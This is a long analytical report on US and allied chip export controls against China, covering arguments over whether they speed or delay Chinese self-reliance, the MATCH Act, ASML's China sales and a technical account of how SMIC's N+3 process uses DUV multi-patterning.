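Beijing spent decades pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally worked better. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell tell this history in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, and say chipmakers were similarly reluctant to buy Chinese tools. One unreliable machine in a chip factory can ruin the work of all the others, so a manager who could buy from Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron had little reason to help a Chinese newcomer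 find the faults in its product.

A ban leaves the manager to choose between a mediocre local machine, a smuggled one and none at all. Even the threat of a ban has some of this effect, because a factory that can still buy American tools can't be sure of getting spare parts in five years. Castro argues that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses on technology that they may lose at the next change of rules or administration. Equipment companies told CSIS in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were designing out American tools. Many of the equipment companies were still selling more to China each year because the industry there was growing so fast, but they were selling much less than they would have otherwise.

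Orders give a Chinese toolmaker money for research. They also give it time on a working production line, which Beijing could not easily buy. Its engineers can see how a machine behaves over thousands of wafers, fix what goes wrong and return with a better version that is less risky for the next customer to buy. This is why CSIS puts so much weight on customers, arguing that the most important effect of the controls has been to align Chinese demand with Chinese suppliers' product plans. The rise in local toolmakers' market share since 2021 fits that account, although CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older chips.

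A November 2026 editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the same loop for chips, calling it a "virtuous cycle" in which AI demand raises chipmakers' profits and the profits pay for research. It cited SMIC, whose net profit had more than doubled in a year and which spent $258.4 million on research in the third quarter. These figures show that SMIC has money to reinvest, but not how much of it comes from customers who would have bought foreign chips if not for the controls, since the newspaper itself credits the AI boom.

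The MATCH Act might extend the mechanism to machines that ASML has already sold, by cutting off their servicing. In an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times in December 2026, Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, said that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company hoping to build scanners, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Welingelichte Kringen's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans voorstel voor verdere exportbeperking* reports that Dassen also thinks the act could speed up illegal copying. Chinese engineers can already dismantle a scanner if its owner is willing to stop using it. A servicing ban would make owners more willing, because they would expect the machines to fail anyway, and it would put trained people on the job market.

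### Lost sales and foreign research budgets

Controls might also weaken the companies that China is trying to catch. Toolmakers and chip designers fund research from sales, so a ban that cuts their revenue should eventually slow their progress. CounterPunch's *The Chip War Against China is Failing* (2026) supports this argument with economic modelling by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington institute that Castro heads. The essay adds that Beijing can cover its companies' losses, while American companies are subject to market pressures. The Economist also argues that toolmakers' Chinese sales help to fund the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals.

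The logic is sound, but it depends on companies being unable to replace the lost sales, and so far ASML has replaced them easily. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €11 billion. For 2026, ASML expects revenue of €44–45 billion, with about 20 percent from China, or roughly €9 billion. Its sales outside China would therefore rise from about €22 billion to about €36 billion in a year, leaving it much more to spend on research even as China buys less.

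A full ban on servicing would hurt ASML more. Dassen has said it could cut revenue by 14–15 percent and operating income by 16–17 percent. An analyst cited by Reuters expected the US bill to cost the company only a single-digit percentage of sales. The argument is stronger for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which depend on China for a bigger share of their revenue than ASML does. It would be stronger for all three if the AI boom ended and other customers stopped queuing for machines.

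### Money, engineers, a home market and BeiDou

Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* reports that China's national chip investment funds raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. It puts total state support between 2014 and 2023 at $142 billion, more than three times the American figure.

This money pays for a lot of engineers. Researchers in China publish twice as many papers on chip design and production as those in the United States, according to Georgetown University figures cited by CSIS. Papers are a loose measure of skill in a factory, and Huawei offers more practical evidence. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones within three years and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards, TRT World reported. Huawei spent $23.8 billion on research in 2022, when its profit fell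 by 69 percent. Castro adds that its executives have openly acknowledged that US policy played a part in the company's transformation. Ren's figures show how fast a determined company can change suppliers. But Huawei could switch only to parts that somebody in China could make, and most of what a phone or network maker buys is far easier to replace than a lithography scanner.

China's domestic market is large enough for a Chinese supplier to reach considerable scale without selling abroad. Huang has put the country's AI market at $50 billion, and Dassen expects its demand for chipmaking equipment to stay very strong in 2027 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

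Those who think China will succeed often point to BeiDou, its satellite navigation system. According to TRT World's commentary on the Mate 60 Pro, the United States at first restricted exports of GPS technology, which it had created mainly for military use. Russia, China and the European Union each built their own system, and the United States lost its monopoly.

BeiDou shows that a state with enough money and a security motive can replace a technology that it does not trust a rival to supply, though China took from 2000, when it launched the first satellites, until 2020 to complete worldwide coverage. Chips are a harder case, because a navigation system only has to be accurate enough, while a chip industry has to compete with rivals that keep improving. For most of the time that China was building BeiDou, ordinary Chinese users could receive GPS signals for free. This counts against Huang's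 argument, because easy access to the American product did not keep China dependent on it.

### The commercial interests behind the argument

Several of the best-known people who make this case sell to China or want to. Up to $9 billion of ASML's annual sales could be at risk under the MATCH Act. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD say that tighter controls could speed up the development of a fully domestic Chinese chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he did not consider Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "an objective, credible source" on the subject.

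Huang's standing in Congress has fallen since. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November 2026, returned 11 days later after the White House intervened, and in early December faced questions in both chambers about how Nvidia's best chips had been reaching China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them there. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, despite having had government approval.

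None of this makes the argument wrong. The Economist and the CSIS paper reach similar conclusions, and neither comes from a company that sells chips or tools. ITIF, however, has corporate supporters, as the note on Castro's article discloses. The executives' most useful statements are probably the ones that don't help their case, such as Dassen's admission that a ban might slow China down.

### A certain outcome with an open date

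Even if China is certain to become self-reliant in chips, it could take five years or twenty-five. On an earnings call in October 2026, Fouquet said that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", but that they would still have "a very, very long way to go". He thought a major Chinese competitor was unlikely, and noted that people had been raising the possibility for 25 years. These remarks are compatible with his desert analogy, but the emphasis is very different. Each version suits its audience, because ASML benefits when investors believe it has no serious rival and when governments believe a ban would create one. Chinese forecasts are more optimistic. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, expects domestic lithography equipment to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to Global Times' *ASML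 calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

The Economist also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It says the MATCH Act, which Congress had not yet passed when the article appeared, would do little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. But it warns that China could not expand its production of 28 nm chips without new DUV machines, and it quotes David Dai of the broker Bernstein, who says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Both claims can be true only if the act would limit how many chips China can make while speeding up China's work on tools.

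Castro answers that delay is not the same as strategic success, because China may emerge from it as a stronger competitor. Castro reasonably questions the value of a delay, but concedes that there is one. People who support controls to gain a few years can agree that China will eventually become self-reliant. To change their minds, someone would have to show that the delay is very short or that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

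### A drive that began before the controls

China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States added Huawei to its Entity List and eight years before the broad export controls of October 2022. Beijing also set a target of supplying 70 percent of the country's chips domestically by the end of 2025. If China was already trying this hard, it is fair to ask how much the controls could have added to its effort.

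The CSIS paper argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers more customers. China reached only about 30 percent in 2025, and its companies had been slow to adopt the more advanced Chinese chips and tools despite years of state funding. In this account, the controls did little to change the government's goals but made companies much more willing to buy Chinese products. This argument is better than the general claim that sanctions made China determined, and it explains the timing of the change in tool purchases.

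Still, it doesn't prove that Beijing needed Washington's help. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. A government that can give such orders can create captive customers, although it might have hesitated while its companies could freely buy better products. CSIS also acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localisation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the controls from those of Beijing's spending and instructions.

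China's early start supports the inevitability claim because it suggests that the drive would continue even if Washington lifted every restriction. It weakens the dependence claim most, because in 2014 the Chinese government began paying for substitutes even though Chinese companies could buy almost any chip they wanted. More recently, Beijing has restricted purchases of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to license.

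## The case that export controls can delay it for years

Many supporters of export controls expect China to make its own advanced chips in the end. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that China "will likely eventually be able to" build a fully domestic AI chip industry. His concern is whether the United States equips China to compete in AI now. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on US technology policy, told the same site that nobody could keep China dependent on Western technology indefinitely. He wants to ensure that when China becomes more independent, "the strategic balance still favors us".

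Some supporters hope for more than a delay. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, said the MATCH Act would give America "an enduring lead", according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). An enduring lead is much harder to promise than a delay of a few years, and the case for delay doesn't depend on it.

### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

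Chris McGuire makes this case most fully in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He helped develop US export controls when he worked in government, so he is partly judging his own work.

He recalls that US officials once aimed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of China. Under that policy, Washington could allow China better equipment each time the leading chipmakers advanced. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the US needed "as large of a lead as possible". The rules issued a month later set fixed limits, such as 14 nm for processors. If China stays at a fixed limit, the gap widens every time TSMC reaches a new node, even if Chinese chipmakers improve at the old one.

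McGuire says that China was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three by November 2025. He puts it five behind when measured by the most advanced node at which it could make as many chips as it wanted. He expects the gap in AI chips to grow faster. When he testified, China's best AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American chip, and he calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that this will fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. It would fall that far even if Huawei doubled the power of its best chip, provided Nvidia made its own ten times as powerful.

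Company plans often slip, and a comparison of single chips leaves out the fact that Huawei links very large numbers of them into clusters. But clusters need many chips, and Huawei has few to spare. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, puts Huawei's planned output of its newest AI chips for the year at 750,000, which together would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce.

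The gap also widens only if the leaders keep advancing, which export controls do nothing to ensure. If TSMC and Nvidia slowed down, China could catch up at its present pace. And the limit has moved, since SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm.

### Why money cannot quickly replace the machines

Machines account for 70–80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, according to McGuire. The factory needs every type of machine, so a single missing one can hold up production. A government that controls the only supplier of an essential machine can therefore limit the whole factory. Supporters call such a machine a chokepoint, a term the MATCH Act's sponsors apply to equipment that China cannot build itself.

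Lithography comes closest to the ideal case for export controls. ASML sells all of the world's EUV scanners and about 90 percent of its immersion DUV scanners, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026). Washington has some power over ASML because the light sources in its machines come from Cymer, a company in California.

An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 parts. It makes light by firing a laser at falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and directs the light with mirrors. McGuire says that if one of these mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest flaw would be less than two centimetres high. DUV scanners are simpler, but a defect the size of a bacterium in one of their lenses would still ruin the image. A Chinese company that wants to replace ASML must therefore also replace ASML's specialised suppliers,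 or find Chinese companies that can.

Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by doing the work and could not write it all down. A team that takes a scanner apart can measure a mirror without learning how to polish one. More money will pay for more teams, but each still has to build a part, test it, find out what went wrong and try again. McGuire notes that China has been extremely good at copying and scaling up other technologies, such as solar panels and batteries, but lags further in chipmaking equipment than in almost any other field.

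China's own record offers some support for this. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, notes that leading Chinese toolmakers had state money before the broad US controls of 2022. AMEC received an investment from the national chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Yet *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found little progress in Chinese lithography over five years. This suggests that subsidies alone have not been enough, though progress could still speed up, because a company may work on a machine for years before it has anything to sell.

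Critics reply that companies adapt. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* compares the policy to whack-a-mole. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia slowed the data connections on its best AI chips to below the legal limit and kept selling them to China. ASML did not need to redesign anything, because the Dutch rules still let it sell older immersion scanners that SMIC could use for 7 nm chips. The objection is a good one against performance limits that suppliers can stay just under, but it has less force against a ban on a whole category of machine, which is why McGuire wants one.

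### The Mate 60 Pro as a failure of enforcement

In September 2023, after Huawei released the phone, Luke Lin, an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, said Washington had issued its sanctions "too late and made them too lenient". The Strategist's *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* blamed loopholes and lax enforcement, and urged the US to fix both if it wanted to slow China down. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* acknowledged that the phone revealed weaknesses in the controls, but argued that they were still limiting how many chips of this kind China could make.

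Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the US had acted in the wrong order. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports his testimony that it had moved to deny China the most sophisticated machines but not "the machines that make the machines". He called the result the "worst of both worlds", because American companies lost sales and China advanced anyway.

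The sales figures support the complaint about loopholes. According to McGuire, Chinese companies bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres blame the Dutch government, which did not complete its controls until September 2024 and so gave Chinese buyers about two years to stockpile. McGuire also cites a congressional finding that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

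Most of those machines reached China too late to have made the Mate 60 Pro's processor. The licences that US officials approved for SMIC's suppliers in 2020 and 2021 are better evidence of leniency in the phone's case. The later sales help explain how SMIC could keep expanding after the controls tightened.

SMIC has had to do without EUV scanners, but it could keep buying immersion scanners and used them to reach 7 nm. This is what we would expect if controls work when enforced. But withholding EUV scanners delays China only to the extent that immersion scanners cannot do the same job.

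### Whether controls make China try harder

One answer to the claim that export controls speed up China's chip development is that Beijing would pursue it anyway. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says Beijing made its choice long ago. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times in November 2026, he said that Chinese leaders "intend to either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". If he is right, lifting the controls would not make them give up.

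Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, agrees that strict controls would now add little to Beijing's drive for self-reliance, because Chinese leaders know Washington could cut off supplies at any time. But his 2026 essay is mainly about AI chips, so he may still hold his 2022 view that limits on older machines could backfire.

Kuiken's answer addresses the government's intentions, but the stronger version of the acceleration argument is that controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese machines. According to Bresnick's evidence, Beijing has told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, and data centres to buy more than half of their chips at home, so government orders also create captive customers.

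In its study of allied controls, CSIS makes the more testable claim that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. If controls were the main spur to progress, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to copy. Still, given this finding, those who say that controls speed China up need to show where this has happened. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Journal that tighter access could bring China's timeline forward, but that "it is going to take a while".

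### What supporters want the time for

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Bresnick calls its shortage of chips the greatest threat to that goal. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate banking committee that computing power is China's "principal chokepoint" in AI. Supporters therefore think delaying China by a few years now is worth more than an equally long delay later.

Some Chinese AI companies are already short of computing power. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents that its chatbot would read, because it needed the computing power for training. Its rival Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions in July. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of these shortages. US limits on chip sales caused some of the shortages, as did the limits on chipmaking machines, and it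 is hard to say how much each contributed.

The military case is more specific. Bresnick draws on a Georgetown study of thousands of purchasing documents from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They include requests for drone swarms that coordinate attacks, software that picks out targets, and systems that advise commanders. He thinks the PLA may want the advisory systems to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. The PLA can get American chips through middlemen, or it can adopt Chinese AI models trained on American chips. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents.

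Bresnick admits that some of these uses, particularly computer vision, don't need advanced chips. According to Sanders, the benefit of delay is also limited because building the most capable AI takes more computing power each year, but reaching any given level of capability takes less. A chip shortage may therefore keep China behind the leaders for a long time but delay its access to a particular military tool for much less time.

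Delay is also worth little if nobody uses the time. Bresnick calls export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and says it should use that time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and try out its own AI systems. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, wants the time used to expand allied supplies of components and deploy American AI widely (FDD, 2025). Rasser would also use it to strengthen alliances and influence how governments regulate AI.

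### Broad bans and narrow ones

People who agree that export controls can delay China disagree about how much to restrict. McGuire would ban the sale to anyone in China of any machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced factories use. The MATCH Act is narrower. Its sponsors first proposed nationwide bans on immersion scanners and on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep features at very low temperatures. An amendment dropped the ban on the etching machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

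| Who | What they would restrict | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | All 300 mm equipment, throughout China; allied parts for Chinese toolmakers; servicing of controlled machines | Equipment for smaller wafers |
| MATCH Act sponsors, after the amendment | Immersion scanners, throughout China; nearly all US-controlled goods and services for five named chipmakers | Many other machines for Chinese factories outside the named groups; plants in China under US or allied control |
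| Fedasiuk and Torres | Lithography machines that pass set technical thresholds, whatever the buyer says they are for; servicing of those machines | Less capable lithography machines |
| Rasser | AI chips above a performance threshold, for any buyer in a country of concern | Weaker chips |

McGuire's ban, the broadest option, would also slow China's production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, because most factories making chips at 90 nm and below use 300 mm wafers too. He wants this because he fears that China will dominate that market. Ball was more cautious in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes*, leaving Congress to decide whether to let China gain a hold over older chips. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, argued that the narrower "small yard, high fence" approach was working and that any tightening should not harm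 American chip companies.

Banning only the machines that no Chinese company can build fits the argument for delay better than banning every 300 mm machine. Chinese factories would have no domestic supplier to switch to, at least for some years. The broader ban would also cover types of machine that Chinese toolmakers already sell, giving those companies the customers they need.

### What would count against the argument

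ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) argues that the controls on AI chips largely failed from the start, and that Washington responded each year by trying to plug more loopholes. This points to a problem with the whole argument for controls, which is that supporters can explain both success and failure. When Chinese companies have to use worse chips, supporters can say that the controls are working. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, for example, calls the use of inferior hardware "direct evidence of the strategic friction" that Washington intended. When SMIC makes a better chip, supporters can blame a loophole. McGuire's verdict that controls are "working—but not well enough" would fit almost any outcome.

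Some supporters of the controls admit bad results. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, which praised the October 2022 rules, said in December 2024 that the controls were not slowing China's progress as intended. Stronger claims have already proved wrong. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, notes that commentators called US sanctions a "lethal blow" to Huawei, which has since returned to the top end of the phone market.

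Supporters of export controls can reasonably blame a loophole for a Chinese success if there is independent evidence of the loophole. ASML's sales figures and the licences for SMIC's suppliers provide such evidence. But Washington revised its rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and allied companies were still servicing machines in SMIC's most advanced factory in late 2025. If every version of the controls has loopholes, supporters cannot defend the policy by describing a version that no government has managed to carry out.

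McGuire's forecast for the end of 2027 is a fair test because he knew about the loopholes in the controls when he made it. If Huawei's best AI chip then has 15 percent of the power of Nvidia's best, he will have been wrong about how fast the gap between the two chips was growing, and he could not easily blame the loopholes.

Governments have enforced the ban on selling EUV scanners to China, so it tests how much delay an enforced control can cause. McGuire cites a statement by ASML's chief executive, reported in December 2024, that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. If Chinese factories were making chips in volume on Chinese EUV scanners by 2030, the most tightly enforced control would have delayed China by much less than supporters expect.

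If the allies agreed to restrict servicing, that would be the most direct test of the chokepoint argument. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without ASML. If ASML's engineers left and SMIC was still making as many 7 nm-class chips two years later, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

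DeepSeek may provide an earlier but weaker test. People familiar with its work told the Journal that it was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 matched the best American models, it would show that Chinese chips are good enough for the most demanding AI work, but not that China can make enough of them.

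## How far SMIC can shrink chips without EUV lithography

SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than a TSMC process that uses EUV. SMIC makes these chips with DUV immersion scanners, which cannot print such fine lines directly, so it prints coarser lines and multiplies them by depositing and etching thin films. SMIC could take this method further, but each extra step makes the chips slower to produce, more expensive and more likely to be defective. Analysts disagree about whether another round of shrinking is possible or worthwhile.

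### What a scanner can print in one exposure

A standard formula in optics gives the finest repeating pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. A wider cone carries finer detail. In air it cannot exceed 1, but light bends more in water, and the film of water in the best immersion scanners raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 stands for everything else that a factory can improve, such as the angle of the lighting, the photoresist and the mask (the plate that carries the pattern). For parallel lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, because the lens would miss the light it needs to form an image of them. Factories can get k1 down to about 0.28 in volume production.

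At a k1 of 0.28, an immersion scanner has a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. An EUV scanner has a smaller numerical aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm, so the same k1 gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm and a pitch of 23 nm. In practice, factories run EUV at a higher k1, partly because an EUV exposure uses fewer photons, and random variation in how many land on each spot makes the lines rough. At a k1 of 0.4, the EUV pitch is about 33 nm.

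The DUV limit is visible in Huawei's Kirin 9030, the N+3 processor in the Mate 80 phones. Ahmad and Wagner measured three of its middle wiring layers at a pitch of 80–82 nm. Chipmakers usually give these layers the finest pitch that a single DUV exposure can print, because a finer one would require paying for multi-patterning.

### How multi-patterning produces finer lines

The most direct method is to print and etch twice. Engineers divide the pattern between two masks, with every other line on each. The factory prints the first set of lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches it into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, prints the second set in the gaps and etches again, which leaves lines at a pitch of 40 nm. A third round could reduce the pitch to about 27 nm. But the scanner has to place each new set of lines exactly between the old ones. If the gaps should be 20 nm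 wide and the second set lands 4 nm off, the gaps will alternate between 16 and 24 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids that problem by printing only once. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and deposits a thin, even film over them. It then etches straight down, removing the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaving it on their sides. When the factory removes the mandrels, each one leaves behind two thin walls of film, called spacers, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. The film's thickness sets the width of the spacers, and deposition machines can control that thickness to a fraction of a nanometre.

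In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory does this twice. It etches the pattern of the first spacers into a layer below, uses the etched lines as new mandrels, and forms spacers on those. Each printed line becomes four, so a printed pitch of 80 nm becomes 20 nm.

| Method | Finest pitch at k1 = 0.28 | Finest pitch at the floor, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One immersion DUV exposure | 80 nm | 71 nm |
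| Double patterning | 40 nm | 36 nm |
| Quadruple patterning | 20 nm | 18 nm |
| One EUV exposure | 23 nm | 20 nm |

These figures are for plain parallel lines, the only pattern spacers can produce. The lines come out joined at the ends in long loops, but a circuit needs separate pieces of wire, so the factory has to print extra patterns, called cuts, to remove the unwanted parts. It also has to print the holes that connect one layer of wires to the next, and may have to divide them among several masks. The scanner must align all of these as in ordinary lithography.

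### What each extra step costs

A layer exposed twice takes twice as much scanner time. Quadruple patterning needs only one exposure to form the lines, but it adds two rounds of deposition and etching, followed by the steps that cut the lines. Multi-patterning therefore takes time on deposition, etching and inspection machines as well as on scanners.

Alignment gets harder as the pitch shrinks. The finest wires on N+3 are about 23 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. A cut whose edge should fall in the middle of a gap can be off by only about 5 nm before it reaches a wire. Small errors also spread, because a mandrel that is slightly too wide makes the gaps on either side of it uneven, and a second round of spacers carries that error forward and adds its own.

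Each step also brings another chance of a defect. If every extra pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 20 passes would spoil 18 percent. TechInsights has warned that N+3 yields will collapse unless the several patterning steps for its fine wiring line up extremely precisely, Saleem reports in *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues that a chip's performance matters more than the name of its node, but he concedes that multi-patterning takes longer and costs significantly more, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). He says this makes it better suited to specialised batches than to mass-market products, though Huawei does use it for phones.

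### From N+2 to N+3

Rumours of a Chinese 5 nm chip circulated for most of 2025. When Huawei launched a folding laptop that May, some observers thought its Kirin X90 processor might be one. In *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025), TechInsights found that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, the 7 nm process used for the Mate 60 Pro's processor, and wrote that SMIC's "5nm (N+3) process node remains elusive".

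SMIC's N+3 process appeared that December in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights described it as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Reuters reported the finding in *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025).

TechInsights sells its measurements, but Ahmad and Wagner published many of theirs in June 2026. They sliced through a Kirin 9030 and imaged the layers with an electron microscope. They did the same to the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes for MediaTek on its N6 process. TSMC could use any equipment for N6, including EUV, so the comparison gives some idea of what SMIC has to do differently.

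| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N7 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | No | No | No | Some layers | Yes |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 51 |
| Fin pitch (nm) | – | 30–32 | 33 | 34 | – |
| Finest metal pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 240 | 210 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | At most about 93 | 113.4 | About 91 | 107.7 | About 138 |

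The N+3 and N6 figures come from the teardown, and the N+2 pitches follow from the reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report. The N+2 density is calculated from the size of its standard cells, assuming SMIC packed them as tightly as on N+3. The N7 and N5 columns mostly hold commonly published estimates. All densities are for an idealised mix of logic cells, and real chips vary.

A standard cell on N+3 takes up 18 percent less area than one on N+2. Roughly half of that reduction comes from a tighter gate pitch and half from a shorter cell. SMIC also saves space with three layout techniques. Each transistor has only two fins, where early fin-based processes used three or four. The contact to the gate sits directly on top of the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side. Neighbouring cells are one gate's width apart instead of two. TSMC also used this last technique on N6, which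 is denser than N7 even though its pitches are no smaller.

In Saleem's account of the TechInsights work, by contrast, N+3 brought little improvement in gate or fin pitch, and the gains came mainly from the wiring. If the gate pitch were still 63 nm, the density would be about 103 million, below N6 instead of above it. Ahmad and Wagner's figures are more convincing because they published images and dimensions, and the dimensions agree with each other. N+3 has three lines of one wiring layer for every two gates, and three times that layer's 38 nm pitch equals twice the 57 nm gate pitch. Still, Ahmad and Wagner sampled only a handful of cuts through the chip, so an individual measurement could be off by a nanometre or so.

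The resolution formula explains how SMIC seems to have made each layer. Chipmakers number the wiring layers upwards from M0, which connects transistors inside a cell and has the 32.5 nm pitch. Double patterning would require mandrels at a 65 nm pitch, but an immersion scanner cannot print a pitch finer than 71 nm, so SMIC needed quadruple patterning. The wire widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with that method and would be odd for a single EUV exposure. The fins are also consistent with quadruple patterning, from mandrels at a 128 nm pitch. M1 and M2 have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can only just achieve. For M1, SMIC would have to print a 76 nm pitch, which requires a k1 of about 0.27.

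On N6, the equivalent layers need at most double patterning. The two processes have nearly the same density, but N+3 needs more patterning to achieve it. Counting the masks would show how much more, and TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set for subscribers in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

Two processes with equal density can still differ in quality. TSMC offers N6 customers one set of cells for small, cheap chips and another with more fins for fast ones, but Ahmad and Wagner found only one set in the Kirin 9030. The processor performs about as well as those in top Android phones from three years earlier and uses much more power than current rivals. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better designs, but much of it comes from TSMC's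 newer processes, which let a chip run at the same speed at a lower voltage.

### Why a tighter pitch than Intel's does not mean a better process

The teardown's most quoted result was that SMIC's N+3 has a tighter metal pitch than 18A, Intel's most advanced process. The minimum metal pitch is 32.5 nm on N+3 and 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake laptop processors, which are made on 18A. Yet N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area than the most compact version of 18A.

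The 32.5 nm figure is for M0, which only makes short connections within a cell. Signals travel from cell to cell on higher layers, where N+3 is no finer than N6. On M2, the first layer to cross between cells, both processes have a 40 nm pitch.

SMIC also has to use M0 for power. Each cell on N+3 has a power rail along its top and bottom edges. The rails are 55 nm wide, more than twice the width of the signal wires, and SMIC has to fit five signal wires between them. On 18A, Intel delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals in the front layers. Intel says this raises density by about 10 percent and lets it use looser pitches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. The process can support a 32 nm pitch, but Intel chose 36 nm for Panther Lake.

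The transistors also differ. On 18A, the gate wraps fully around the channel that carries the current, while on N+3 it covers three sides of a fin. The full wrap controls the current better, which helps a chip use less power. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* called N+3's density without EUV "an indisputable technological achievement", but said it didn't make the process competitive with 18A. That seems right, since SMIC's tight M0 makes up for things the company cannot yet do.

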